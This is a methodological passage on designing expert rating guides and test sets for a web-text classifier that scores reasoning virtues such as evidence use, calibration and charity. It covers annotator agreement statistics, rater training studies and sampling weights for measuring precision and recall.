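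Suppose instead that the council had approved only six plans. Ewa's miscalibration would be zero and Farid's would be (0.95 − 0.6)² = 0.1225, even though both texts would be the same. An annotator who preferred Ewa's text would be right about calibration in this second case and wrong in the first.

Real experts can make Ewa's mistake. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* examines 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports. In 2,013 of them, analysts used expressions such as "likely", which the researchers could convert into numbers. These forecasts were very well calibrated on the whole, but underconfident. A rating guide that gave points for caution would have pushed the analysts to be even more underconfident.

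Annotators can still score two related things. The first is expressed certainty, on a scale from "leaves the question open" to "allows no doubt". This item describes the writing, so neither end of the scale should count as better. *Developing a text based measure of humility in inquiry (2024)*, which covers articles in economics, psychology and sociology, similarly treats rhetorical humility as a separate dimension from epistemic humility.

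Calibration here means how well the author's confidence fits the evidence on the page. It needs a scale with the best score in the middle, running from "far too unsure" (−2) through "about right" (0) to "far too sure" (+2). Averaging these scores can mislead. If one annotator gives −2 and another gives +2, the average is 0, or "about right", which neither of them believes. Averaging each score's distance from zero instead gives 2, which shows that both annotators found the calibration poor.

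Both items should refer to the page's main claim, which the annotator copies out before scoring. Otherwise an author could hedge ten minor points, assert the major one flatly, and still be rated as balanced. Under the second item, a plumber who states a diagnosis bluntly and gives no reasons would score as overconfident, even if the plumber is nearly always right. A classifier that matches these ratings should therefore be described as measuring the fit between confidence and displayed evidence, rather than calibration, which the ratings can't establish.

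### Whether hedged language goes with accuracy

Expressed certainty could still be a useful clue if careful forecasters tend to write in a recognizable way. Researchers can test this on forecasting sites, where people give probabilities, explain their reasons, and later learn what happened.

*Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (Zong, Ritter and Hovy, 2020) analyzed 55,099 forecasts with written explanations by 2,284 members of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. It adjusted each Brier score for question difficulty and compared the 500 best forecasters with the 500 worst. The best forecasters expressed uncertainty in a larger share of their statements, used more tentative words, and quoted outside sources more often. Their explanations were also longer, averaging 69 words and punctuation marks compared with 47.

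A classifier that saw only the text told the two groups apart about 70% of the time. When the researchers ranked forecasters by the text of their first explanation alone, 64 to 67 of the top 100 belonged to the better half, depending on the model. When they ranked forecasters by the accuracy of that first forecast instead, 62 did.

The results so far favor hedging, but the same researchers found the opposite in 16,044 notes on company earnings by 19 financial analysts. When they compared forecasts by the same analyst, the more accurate ones contained fewer uncertain statements. They suggest that good forecasters hedge more in general, while any one person is more likely to be right when feeling sure. The analysts who hedged more tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.24), but 19 people are too few to settle the matter. A classifier for web pages compares pages by different authors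 and by the same author, so if the researchers are right, the two effects would pull its scores in opposite directions.

*Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) tested tentative words again in two larger collections. Among 485 paid online forecasters, who wrote 27,507 explanations, the correlation between tentative words and accuracy was 0.17. In four years of data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran large forecasting experiments, it was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Training in probability improved accuracy there but, after adjusting for the length of the explanation, reduced the use of tentative words.

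Two other features predicted accuracy in both collections. One was the use of a comparison class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. Asked whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, one forecaster described how its leader behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted when the last such launch had taken place. Only the second used a comparison class. Using one had a correlation with accuracy of 0.18 in the first collection and 0.32 in the second. The other feature was dialectical complexity, or weighing conflicting perspectives, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. Both predicted accuracy better than the length of the explanation did.

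These results suggest that annotators judging whether confidence fits the evidence should check whether the author considers how similar cases turned out and deals with reasons to doubt the claim. They should look for the comparison itself and not rely on the author's statement that they made one. In one year, forecasters ticked a box to say they had used a comparison class. Their answers correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, compared with 0.33 for a program that searched the text.

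However, the program relies on words such as "last", "average" and "year", so it may give a high score to any text full of dates and statistics. The correlations are also small. Squaring the largest, 0.32, gives about 0.10, so comparison classes account for roughly a tenth of the variation in accuracy. That figure comes from averaging each person's explanations over a year, and the correlation for a single page would almost certainly be smaller.

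Neither research team measured calibration on its own. The Brier score and similar measures also reward discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If half of a set of events occur, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who gives 90% to every event that occurs and 10% to every event that doesn't is underconfident but gets a better score, 0.01. The cues in these studies therefore point to accurate forecasters, who may not be the best calibrated.

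### Charity and the missing opponent

Suppose a page says, "Supporters of the cycle lane claim that nobody needs a car to buy bread." An annotator who has never followed the dispute can't tell whether this is a fair summary or a straw man, a distorted version of the supporters' position that is easier to attack. It might accurately quote one supporter whom the others find embarrassing. The sentence would then be true but still uncharitable if the supporters' main argument is that the lane makes the route to school safer.

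Annotators therefore need a short briefing on each dispute, ideally written by people who hold the views in question. They should first record whether the page mentions an opposing view, because a page that takes sides in a live dispute and ignores the other side fails at charity differently from one that misrepresents it. They can then use the briefing to score accuracy, by asking whether informed opponents would accept the page's summary of their view, and strength, by asking whether the page deals with the opponents' main argument or a trivial one. Reddit members' accusations of straw-manning can serve as weak labels, but an accuser usually has a stake in the argument.

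Intellectual humility is closely related to charity, and D'Alonzo and colleagues describe in detail how they rated it. They took definitions that Guo and colleagues published in 2024 for conversations about religion and adapted them to politics. Three student annotators labelled a sample of 350 Reddit comments, two to each comment. They discussed the first 50 together, then worked separately in rounds of up to 100, reviewing every disagreement and revising the definitions after each round. They also dropped labels that applied to fewer than four comments.

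In the last round, the annotators' unweighted mean kappa across seven labels was 0.63. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Agreement varied widely between labels. It was high for labels that annotators could often recognize from the wording, such as admitting a gap in one's knowledge (1.00), asking for information (0.91) and presenting an opinion as one's own (0.87). It was much lower for respectful engagement with other views (0.38), condescension (0.36) and close-minded absolutism (0.22).

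The labels closest to charity were thus among the least reliable, though a few different decisions could have changed the exact figures, since respectful engagement occurred in only 11 comments and admitted gaps in 8. One cause that a better guide could remove may be the definition of close-minded absolutism, which combines strong, definitive language with a failure to acknowledge other perspectives. Two annotators might agree that a comment sounds certain but disagree about whether it acknowledges other views, and the single label wouldn't show which part they disagreed on. Separate items for expressed certainty and for the presence of an opposing view would show this.

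D'Alonzo and colleagues define respectful engagement as responding thoughtfully to other perspectives in a way that acknowledges their validity or rationale. This also differs from charity, because a writer can do it warmly and still get the other side's position wrong. Their annotators could read the original post and another comment, so they could often see the view under discussion, whereas most web pages don't include the opponent's own words.

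The charity score should not depend on tone. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that a humble comment can still express anger or disagreement, and so can a charitable one. Workers in Jaidka's study judged whether tweets were "positive/respectful", and pairs of them agreed 61.3% of the time. They were unsure how to rate sarcasm, which often uses very polite language to express contempt. Raters can avoid judging how friendly a comment sounds by asking whether opponents would accept its summary of their view.

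### How these items differ from general argument quality

Researchers who study argument quality have their own lists of dimensions. Wachsmuth and colleagues proposed a well-known one in 2017, with three main branches. The logical branch covers whether an argument's premises are believable, relevant to its conclusion and sufficient to support it. The rhetorical branch covers whether the argument persuades its audience. The dialectical branch covers whether it helps to resolve the issue, partly by answering the expected objections.

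The logical branch is close to evidence use, but judging whether a premise is believable is a weaker test than checking it against the source. Persuasiveness doesn't belong in a guide for these virtues, because ChangeMyView's deltas already measure it and including it would bring back one of the biases that the expert ratings are meant to expose. A high score on the dialectical branch doesn't guarantee charity, since an author can answer every expected objection after stating each one badly.

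For the grading experiment in his joint post with Brooks and Gordon, Botas also had language models score each forum post's "cooperativeness", which he defined by how clear and helpful the post is to its reader. This differs from charity, because an author could be very considerate to readers while misrepresenting opponents. Botas left out accuracy because he found it hard to measure in practice. A guide that includes faithfulness restores a small part of it, since checking a cited source is easier than checking every claim on a page.

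### A sample guide applied to one passage

Here is an invented passage from a local blog, which links to both of its sources:

> The new cycle lane is killing the high street. The council counted 9,100 shoppers a week before the lane and 8,900 after. A study in another town found that a lane like this cut shop takings by a fifth. Supporters say nobody needs a car to buy bread. Tell that to a family of five. If the lane stays, half of these shops will be shut by Christmas.

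The annotator copies out the main claim, that the lane is killing the high street, and opens the two sources. The council's page gives the same figures but adds that the second count was taken in a wet month. In the study, takings dropped by a fifth during the roadworks and recovered once the lane opened. According to the annotator's briefing, a few supporters did make the remark about bread, but their main argument is about children's safety on the way to school.

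| Item | Scale points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Support present | 0: none. 1: too vague to trace, as in "studies show". 2: a source or observation that readers can check or assess | 2 |
| Relevance | 0: would not support the main claim even if true. 1: weak support. 2: strong support | 1 |
| Faithfulness (open the sources) | 0: a source does not report what the text says. 1: the text leaves out something important. 2: a fair account | 0 |
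| Expressed certainty | From 1 (leaves the question open) to 5 (allows no doubt). Neither end is better | 5 |
| Fit of confidence to evidence | From −2 (far too unsure) through 0 (about right) to +2 (far too sure) | +2 |
| Opposing view present | 0: no. 1: yes | 1 |
| Accuracy (read the briefing) | 0: opponents would reject the summary. 1: some would accept it. 2: most would | 1 |
| Strength (read the briefing) | 0: a trivial argument. 1: a serious but minor one. 2: the main one | 0 |

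Annotators can also mark any item "not applicable" or "can't tell". When they check two sources, the lower faithfulness score counts, so an accurate citation can't make up for a false one. Here the passage would have scored 1 on the council figures alone, because it leaves out the weather, but its use of the study lowers the score to 0.

Relevance gets a 1 because a fall of 200 shoppers, about 2%, is weak support for the claim that a street is dying. The study's relevance is harder to score. Taken at face value, the study would be decent evidence, though it comes from a different town. A guide should tell annotators to score relevance before they open the sources. Otherwise a single fault, misreporting a study, would lower both scores.

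An annotator who read only the passage would see two linked sources, exact numbers and a mention of the other side. The passage scores worst on the items that require outside material. A classifier trained on forum votes might well give it a high score for the features visible in the text, so a gold set without the items that require outside material would be a poor test.

### Separate scores or one overall score

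A designer could instead ask for one overall score per virtue, or even one per page. That would be quicker, and an experienced annotator can consider how faults combine, which adding up item scores handles badly. The passage scores 2, 1 and 0 on the three evidence items. A page that vaguely but honestly mentions a weakly relevant study might score 1, 1 and 1. Both average 1, although the passage misleads readers and the other page only gives them weak evidence.

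Counting labels can be just as crude. D'Alonzo and colleagues classed a comment as humble if it had more humble labels than arrogant ones. By that rule, a comment that says "in my opinion" and asks a real question counts as humble even if it also describes opponents as less than human. They acknowledge this limitation and recommend that others develop a continuous score. When the two kinds of label were tied, they split the comment into parts and labelled each separately.

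Still, the case for separate scores is stronger in a test of a virtue classifier. If the classifier agrees with experts on the presence of evidence but not on its relevance, separate scores show the designer what the classifier has learned. A single score would show only moderate agreement. A designer can also combine separate scores in any way later, but can't recover them from an overall score. A simple fix for the problem in the example above is to cap the evidence score of any page with a faithfulness score of 0.

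The main risk is that the separate scores may not measure different virtues. An annotator who likes a page may raise every score a little, which psychologists call the halo effect. Assigning different virtues to different annotators reduces this effect but costs more. Designers can also check the results for it. If scores for evidence use and charity rise and fall together almost as closely as two annotators' scores for the same virtue, the annotators may be scoring their general impression of the page both times.

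In Botas's approach, the model gives individual scores and also an overall score at its own discretion. This suggests a compromise for human annotators, who can rate the items first and then give an overall rating, so that their general impression is less likely to influence the item ratings. The designer can compare the overall ratings with the item ratings to learn how experts weigh a missing source against an unfair summary. If the filter needs a single number, she can calculate it from the item ratings with published weights, and anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate it.

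## How many annotators, and how far they agree

A good rating guide reduces disagreement between annotators but doesn't eliminate it. The designer has to decide whom to hire and how many people should read each page, then check whether their scores agree well enough to test a classifier against.

### Who counts as an expert

The items in the sample guide call for different knowledge, so the best judge of one may be a poor judge of another. A building surveyor reading the page on damp cellars knows what evidence would settle the diagnosis, so can judge whether the author's evidence is relevant and their confidence reasonable. A philosopher who marks essays can better judge whether a conclusion follows and whether the author has answered the opponents' main argument, but could miss a false claim about masonry. Fact-checkers routinely trace claims to their sources, as the faithfulness item requires.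 Trained raters with none of these backgrounds can still score items that depend mostly on wording, such as expressed certainty.

Giving candidate annotators a few practice pages is a better way to choose between them than comparing their credentials. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) note in *Better Together* that qualifications, years of experience and reputation predict poorly, or not at all, how reliably a person will judge facts and future events.

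Experts and novices also need different instructions. Van Gelder, who worked on the same research project, makes this point about a 26-page rubric for intelligence reports. Novices need explicit rules, and 26 pages aren't enough to tell them how to judge an argument. Experienced evaluators can often spot the critical fault quickly, and much of the guidance is unnecessary work for them. One solution is to divide the items so that fact-checkers score faithfulness and people used to marking arguments score relevance, with several people on each item.

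### Training, independent rating and adjudication

*Teaching raters to see* (Setnik, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a training program that a designer could adapt. Three trainees were learning to rate a questioning technique that instructors use when reviewing a medical simulation with students. In a two-hour online course, they heard short clips that each contained one element of the technique, rated them, and immediately saw an expert's rating and the reason for it. They then rated 22 realistic recordings on their own. Finally, they met the experts to discuss the recordings where ratings differed most. Together they looked for the cause of each difference, such as two people having listened to different phrases, and reached consensus on 20 of the 22.

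After training, one trainee's ratings correlated at only 0.26 and 0.24 with those of the two experts, whose ratings correlated at 0.91 with each other. All three trainees had more than ten years' experience with the technique, so inexperience doesn't explain the gap. The researchers didn't test the trainees before the course, so it's unknown how much the course improved their ratings.

After training, annotators should rate alone. If they can see one another's scores, later agreement partly measures influence, as with votes on a forum. Adjudication, the settling of disagreements, comes afterwards. In the US intelligence procedure that van Gelder describes, two raters discuss a report and agree on an evaluation, and a third checks it. The raters also write comments explaining each rating. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which draws on social media comments to track harms from AI, two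 annotators worked independently before resolving their differences. The paper reports how far they agreed before the discussion, which is the useful figure because a successful discussion always ends in full agreement.

The designer should keep every individual rating as well as the final score. She needs the individual ratings to see which pages are contested, calculate reliability, or remove an annotator who turns out to have been careless. A consensus score can also hide one person's influence, since the most senior or confident annotator may have won the argument.

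### Four measures of agreement

Suppose Gita and Hugo score five pages for evidence use by adding up their scores on the guide's three evidence items, which gives a total from 0 to 6. Gita gives the pages 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Hugo scores each page one point higher, giving 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

Percent agreement is the share of pages on which they give the same score, which here is zero. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for the agreement one would expect by chance:

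κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the expected agreement. To find p_e, multiply the share of pages to which Gita gives a score by the share to which Hugo gives it, then add up the results for all the scores. Each of them uses five scores once, and four of those scores overlap, so p_e is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16 and kappa is −0.19. By this measure, two people who rank the pages identically do worse than chance, because ordinary kappa counts a near miss as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa fixes this by counting each disagreement according to its size, usually squared, and comes to 0.80.

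Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped some pages. It is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same page and D_e the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole collection. With squared differences, these are 1 and 5 for Gita and Hugo, so alpha is also 0.80.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between documents:

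ICC = σ²_pages / (σ²_pages + σ²_raters + σ²_error).

In the example, the variance between pages is 2.5, the variance between the two raters' averages is 0.5, and no random error remains, so the ICC is 2.5/(2.5 + 0.5) = 0.83. This version of the ICC measures absolute agreement. The version that measures consistency leaves out σ²_raters and gives a perfect 1.

| Measure | Gita and Hugo | How it treats Hugo's extra point |
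|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | As complete disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.19 | As complete disagreement |
| Weighted kappa | 0.80 | As a small disagreement |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | As a small disagreement |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.83 | As a small disagreement |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | Ignores it |

Consistency is enough if the same people rate every page and the designer only wants to rank the pages. If Gita rates half the pages and Hugo, who gives higher scores, rates the other half, Hugo's pages will rank too high, so the designer needs absolute agreement.

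The ICC also depends on how much the pages differ. If the variance between pages were 0.5 instead of 2.5, Hugo's extra point would lower the ICC for absolute agreement to 0.5, although neither annotator had become worse. Fixed thresholds can therefore mislead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that people generally accept kappas above 0.6 and call those above 0.8 strong. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to these statistics, cautions that scores vary with the task, the number of annotators and the balance of labels, so relative comparisons are more informative than absolute ones.

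### Why kappa drops when a quality is rare

Suppose two annotators judge whether each page in two sets of 100 has a certain quality, and they disagree on ten pages in each set. The quality is common in one set and rare in the other.

| | Common quality | Rare quality |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 2 |
| Both say no | 45 | 88 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
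| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Kappa drops from 0.80 to 0.23 because two annotators who say no to almost everything will usually agree by chance. The low figure is still a reason for concern here, because at least one annotator said yes to the rare quality on 12 pages, and both did on only two of them. Researchers often call this drop the kappa paradox and treat the low figure as a flaw in the statistic.

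But kappa is also unstable when a quality is rare. If both annotators had said yes to just two of the ten disputed pages, kappa would have doubled to 0.46. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports an extreme case. On one item, raters gave the same score 78.6% of the time and were never more than a point apart, yet weighted kappa was −0.11. In some of the comparisons in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), one annotator gave the same answer every time. This always makes kappa zero, because observed and expected agreement both equal the share of cases in which the other annotator gave that answer.

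For this reason, *Move Fast and Mend Things* also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes answers. AC1 stays high when one answer dominates. In the example, it is higher for the rare quality than for the common one, which could reassure a designer whose annotators rarely agree on a positive case. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside kappa and alpha, to separate inconsistent judging from the effects of lopsided labels. Publishing all four counts is better, since readers can then calculate any of these figures. This matters especially for charity, because many web pages may never mention an opponent.

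### Fifteen raters and 64 intelligence reports

The study closest to a reliability test for virtue ratings comes from US intelligence. Congress required analysts to meet written standards of reasoning after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence turned these standards into the rubric that van Gelder criticizes. The rubric covers how well analysts describe their sources, express uncertainty, separate information from assumptions, consider alternatives and argue logically, so it overlaps with ratings of evidence use and of how well confidence matches the evidence.

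Marcoci and colleagues tested whether different people would give the same report similar scores. Their 15 raters had experience of marking essays and held or were studying for a research degree, mostly a PhD, in the arts or humanities. Individuals and teams who were trying out an online platform wrote the 64 reports in answer to four invented intelligence problems, each of which came with all the information needed to solve it. The researchers left out one criterion that didn't suit these problems and added up each rater's scores on the remaining eight to give a total for each report.

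The raters trained for two hours. In groups of three, they scored sample reports, first alone and then by consensus, and all the groups discussed where their interpretations differed. They then rated the 64 reports over four working days in supervised sessions, without discussing them, and each rater followed a different random order. At that pace, about 16 reports a day, each annotator would need just over six weeks to rate a gold set of 500 pages.

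For a single rater, the ICC for absolute agreement was 0.366, so about a third of the variation in individual ratings came from real differences between reports. The ICC rose to 0.608 for the average of three raters and 0.897 for the average of all fifteen. The researchers recommend using at least three raters and treating any evaluation by one person with extreme caution.

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts this improvement. If one rater's reliability is ρ, then a share ρ of the variance in the ratings is real and 1 − ρ is scatter. Averaging k raters leaves the real part alone and divides the scatter by k, so the reliability of the average is

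R_k = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

| Raters averaged | Predicted from 0.366 | Reported ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.634 | 0.608 |
| 6 | 0.776 | 0.768 |
| 15 | 0.896 | 0.897 |

The match at 15 doesn't test the formula, because both ICCs come from the same 15 sets of ratings and the formula converts one into the other exactly, apart from rounding. The results for smaller groups are more informative. The researchers calculated the ICC for every possible pair, trio and so on, then averaged the results for each group size. These averages fall slightly short of the formula's predictions, probably because its curve flattens as reliability rises, so groups with unusually poor agreement lower the average more than groups with unusually good agreement raise it.

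A designer who hires two annotators gets only one pair, however, and agreement varied widely between pairs, with a 95% interval from 0.196 to 0.799. Starting from 0.366, she would need seven raters for a reliability of 0.8 and sixteen for 0.9. The formula assumes that raters err independently, which they don't if they share a bias.

Dropping one criterion from the rubric improved reliability almost as much as doubling the number of raters from three to six. The criterion scored the use of charts and other visual information, and raters agreed on it very poorly. Without it, the ICC for three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759, compared with 0.768 for six raters using the full rubric. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this is roughly equivalent to raising one rater's reliability from 0.366 to about 0.51.

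Dropping the visual criterion was reasonable because raters didn't consider visuals essential to good reasoning in these reports. The statistics alone would not have justified it, since scores for "makes accurate judgments and assessments" also correlated weakly with the other scores (0.19, compared with 0.09 for visuals), and accuracy is clearly important. Removing charity because annotators found it hard to score would make the measure more reliable but narrower.

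Web pages may be harder to rate than these reports. The 64 reports addressed only four problems, so the raters could learn what a good answer to each one looked like, whereas annotators of web pages face a new topic almost every time. A single rater's reliability was only poor to fair on the separate criteria, so a designer who wants a score for each virtue may need more than three people per page.

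### How much training helps

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, report two earlier experiments with the same rubric. In the first, 41 postgraduate students had about half an hour to read the rubric but no training in applying it. Three of them rated each of 27 reports. In the second, 36 other students spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three trying to agree on scores for a practice report, then each rated one new report alone. The reliability of the average of three raters' scores was 0.294 in the first experiment and 0.612 in the second. The correlation with expert ratings rose from 0.293 to 0.614.

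These figures probably exaggerate the effect of training. The 95% intervals for reliability are very wide, from −0.330 to 0.654 without training and from −0.101 to 0.894 with it. The researchers also chose the second experiment's 13 reports because raters had disagreed about them most in the first, so agreement would probably have improved somewhat even without training. Students who had trained together also rated the same report. If one group adopted a strict standard, all its members would give their report low scores, which would raise the ICC as if the reports themselves differed. The improvement is smaller on a simpler measure, the average gap between two raters' total scores, which fell from 5.6 points to 4.1 for those 13 reports.

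Training reduced disagreement among raters about how well reports expressed uncertainty and considered alternatives. Raters still differed substantially over how well reports described their sources and how logically they argued, which are the criteria closest to evidence use.

Reliability also depended on how the researchers combined the scores. Under an alternative system, a report had to reach a minimum level on every criterion to earn each overall grade. Reliability was about zero without training and 0.491 with it, both lower than when the researchers simply added up the scores. A rule that caps the evidence score of any page that misreports a source carries a similar risk, because disagreement about one item can change the whole score.

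The experts, who were members of the research team, gave each report an overall mark out of 100. The average of three experts' marks had a reliability of 0.794. This was much higher than the students' reliability, but the experts had spent a long time reading and discussing the reports, so part of their agreement may have come from those discussions.

Comparing two texts may be easier than scoring one. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) asked novices and experts to choose the better reasoned of two written arguments. Novices agreed with one another 70.58% of the time and experts 80.98%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The problems had known solutions, so the researchers could also measure accuracy. Novices chose the argument with the more accurate solution 62.2% of the time and experts 74.4%.

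### Experts, crowd workers and language models

Experts are expensive, so a designer will want to know whether crowd workers or large language models (LLMs) could replace them. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared all three groups' ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The ratings used 21 questions about empathy from four existing or new rating schemes.

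The median weighted kappa between pairs of experts was 0.58. Between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts it was 0.60, and between crowd workers and the experts it was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its results for the separate questions have a median of 0.33.)

The 0.58 compares one expert with another, while the 0.60 compares the model with the median of three experts, which is easier to match because it has less scatter than one person's ratings. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the model was better than an expert. The model also did badly on some questions. On whether a reply dismissed the other person's emotions, its kappa with the experts was only 0.17, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.51.

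Experts agreed most about behavior they could point to in the text. The median kappa was 0.77 for whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.76 for whether it tried to explore the other person's experience, but 0.29 for whether it communicated an understanding of that experience. If ratings of reasoning follow the same pattern, annotators will agree more about whether a page mentions an opposing view than about whether it addresses that view's strongest argument.

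Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues found that even the crowd's average agreed with experts less well than experts agreed with one another. Up to an hour of training didn't close the gap in the one dataset whose crowd workers had received it. When one person replied to a partner's troubles with "Yea, we all wish things were different", experts saw a dismissal. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the other three saw validation, encouragement or understanding.

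Expert agreement doesn't prove that the experts were right. In one dataset, the people who received the support also rated it. On six of nine questions, crowd workers matched those ratings better than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the recipients and crowd workers may both just have been generous. The three experts also co-wrote the paper. They had little training in the rating schemes, so they might have agreed more after the usual repeated practice.

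A designer could still use an LLM to find pages that need a closer look, after testing it against experts on each item separately. It is less suitable for the panel that produces the gold set, because many classifiers are built on language models and an LLM annotator might make some of the same mistakes as the classifier it is meant to check.

### Three causes of disagreement

Adding annotators improves an average whatever the cause of their disagreement, but there is often an easier remedy. In the earlier blog passage about the cycle lane, Ines gives 2 for faithfulness and everyone else gives 0. Her comment doesn't mention the roadworks, and it turns out she never opened the study. She was careless, so she should rate the item again.

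The designer can check for carelessness by putting a few pages in the queue twice, some days apart, and seeing whether each annotator rates them the same way both times. She can also shorten the sessions, since tired people make mistakes. Marcoci and colleagues supervised their sessions partly to manage fatigue. If Ines is careless throughout, the designer should remove all her ratings. Removing only those that differ from the majority would make the remaining annotators look more reliable than they are.

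A vague guide, by contrast, causes consistent disagreement. If the guide doesn't say whether a study from another town can count as strong support, two annotators who read everything may give the passage 1 and 2 for relevance. They will disagree in the same way about every page that relies on evidence from elsewhere. One rater in *Better Together* had trouble with a scale that distinguished "little" detail from "considerable" detail, because reports with three or four sentences seemed to fall between the two. Others complained that the rubric gave credit for headings, or for including a feature even if it was done badly.

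The remedy is to rewrite the item, add an example, and rate the affected pages again under the new wording. The designer should then measure agreement on new pages, since annotators may remember what they decided about the old ones. Rewriting has limits because, as van Gelder points out, even whole textbooks on clear and logical argument don't always agree with each other.

Some disagreements remain even when all the annotators have read the same sources and understand the guide. Suppose a campaigning blogger predicts that half the shops will be shut by Christmas. One annotator rates the prediction as somewhat too sure (+1), and another rates it as far too sure (+2). They agree about the evidence but not about how much a campaigning blogger may exaggerate. Discussion might produce a single number without changing either person's mind. For such pages, the designer should keep both ratings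 and add more annotators, so that the average depends less on who is on the panel. She should also listen to an annotator who regularly disagrees with the others, because they may have noticed something the guide leaves out.

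## Drawing the test documents and measuring the classifier's agreement

Annotators can rate only a few hundred of the billions of pages in a web corpus, so the designer's choice of pages matters as much as her choice of annotators. Forum posts are the easiest to collect, but they would probably make the classifier look better than it is, because it learned from similar posts. Most of the pages it will filter are shop pages, news stories and advice like the page on damp cellars. The designer should therefore draw the gold set from the corpus at the point where the filter will run. If the developer removes spam before that point, the designer should too, since even a poor classifier looks good on a test that is half spam.

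A second, smaller set of forum posts can help explain a bad result. If the classifier agrees with the experts on posts but not on web pages, what it learned doesn't carry over to the web. If it disagrees with them on both, it probably never learned the virtue from the votes.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows that the choice of test pages can affect which classifier of general text quality scores better. On a natural sample of web pages, the classifier from *DataComp-LM* had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a good page above a bad one) of 0.60, compared with 0.66 for FineWeb-Edu, another public classifier. On a small set of hand-picked pages, the *DataComp-LM* classifier scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu scored 0.52. The two sets were also labeled in different ways, so the choice of pages may not fully explain the reversal.

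### Why a balanced test misleads

A virtue that is common on a forum may be rare on the web. Precision, the share of pages the classifier passes that truly have the virtue, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all pages in the corpus that have it.

Take a classifier that passes 80% of the pages with the virtue (its sensitivity) and rejects 90% of the pages without it (its specificity). On a balanced test with 500 pages of each kind, it passes 400 good pages and 50 bad ones, so its precision is 400/450, or 89%. In a corpus of a million pages where 2% have the virtue, it passes 16,000 of the 20,000 good pages and 98,000 of the 980,000 bad ones. Its precision is then 16,000/114,000, or 14%. In general, for a base rate π,

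precision = sensitivity × π / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)).

The classifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but the corpus contains far more bad pages for it to pass by mistake. A filter with 14% precision still raises the share of good pages sevenfold, which might be useful. But a developer who read "89% precision" and expected mostly careful writing would find that six of every seven pages that passed the filter were bad. To reach 50% precision in this corpus at the same sensitivity, the classifier would have to reject about 98.4% of the bad pages.

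### Oversampling and weighting

If 2% of pages have the virtue, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them, too few to measure how many good pages the filter loses. The designer can get more by oversampling pages with high scores, where good pages should be more common, and pages near the cutoff, where a small change in score decides whether a page stays. She also needs some low-scoring pages to see what the filter removes. She then weights each page by the inverse of its sampling probability, so a page that had a 1 in 500 chance of being drawn stands for 500 pages.

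Reflection used this method to test a detector for a rare fault, in which the software that turned its scanned documents into text got stuck and repeated itself. A uniform sample would have contained too few faulty pages to measure recall, the share of them that the detector catches. Reflection therefore oversampled certain content types and ranges of repetition risk, then weighted the results. The detector had a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%, and it wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean pages. If "clean" covers every page without the fault, these figures imply that about one page in 180 was faulty. With a fault that rare, a detector with the same recall that wrongly flagged 10% of clean pages would have a precision of about 5%.

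Here is an invented example for a virtue classifier that keeps the top 10% of a million pages:

| Classifier score | Pages in corpus | Pages rated | Each stands for | Rated good | Estimated good pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50,000 | 100 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Just above the cutoff | 50,000 | 100 | 500 | 10 | 5,000 |
| Just below the cutoff | 50,000 | 100 | 500 | 6 | 3,000 |
| Low | 850,000 | 200 | 4,250 | 2 | 8,500 |

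The last column adds up to 31,500 good pages, a base rate of about 3%. The filter keeps 20,000 of them, so its recall is 63%. It keeps 100,000 pages in total, so its precision is 20%. Without the weights, the base rate would appear to be 9.6% (48 of 500) and recall 83% (40 of 48).

The bottom row is the weak point, because two good pages in the sample represent 8,500. Finding 2 good pages in 200 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.12% to 3.6%, or roughly 1,000 to 30,000 good pages. That uncertainty alone leaves recall between 38% and 83%. The designer can narrow the range by rating more low-scoring pages. She could also group them by a second signal, such as content type, and rate more pages from the groups where she expects the classifier to miss good ones.

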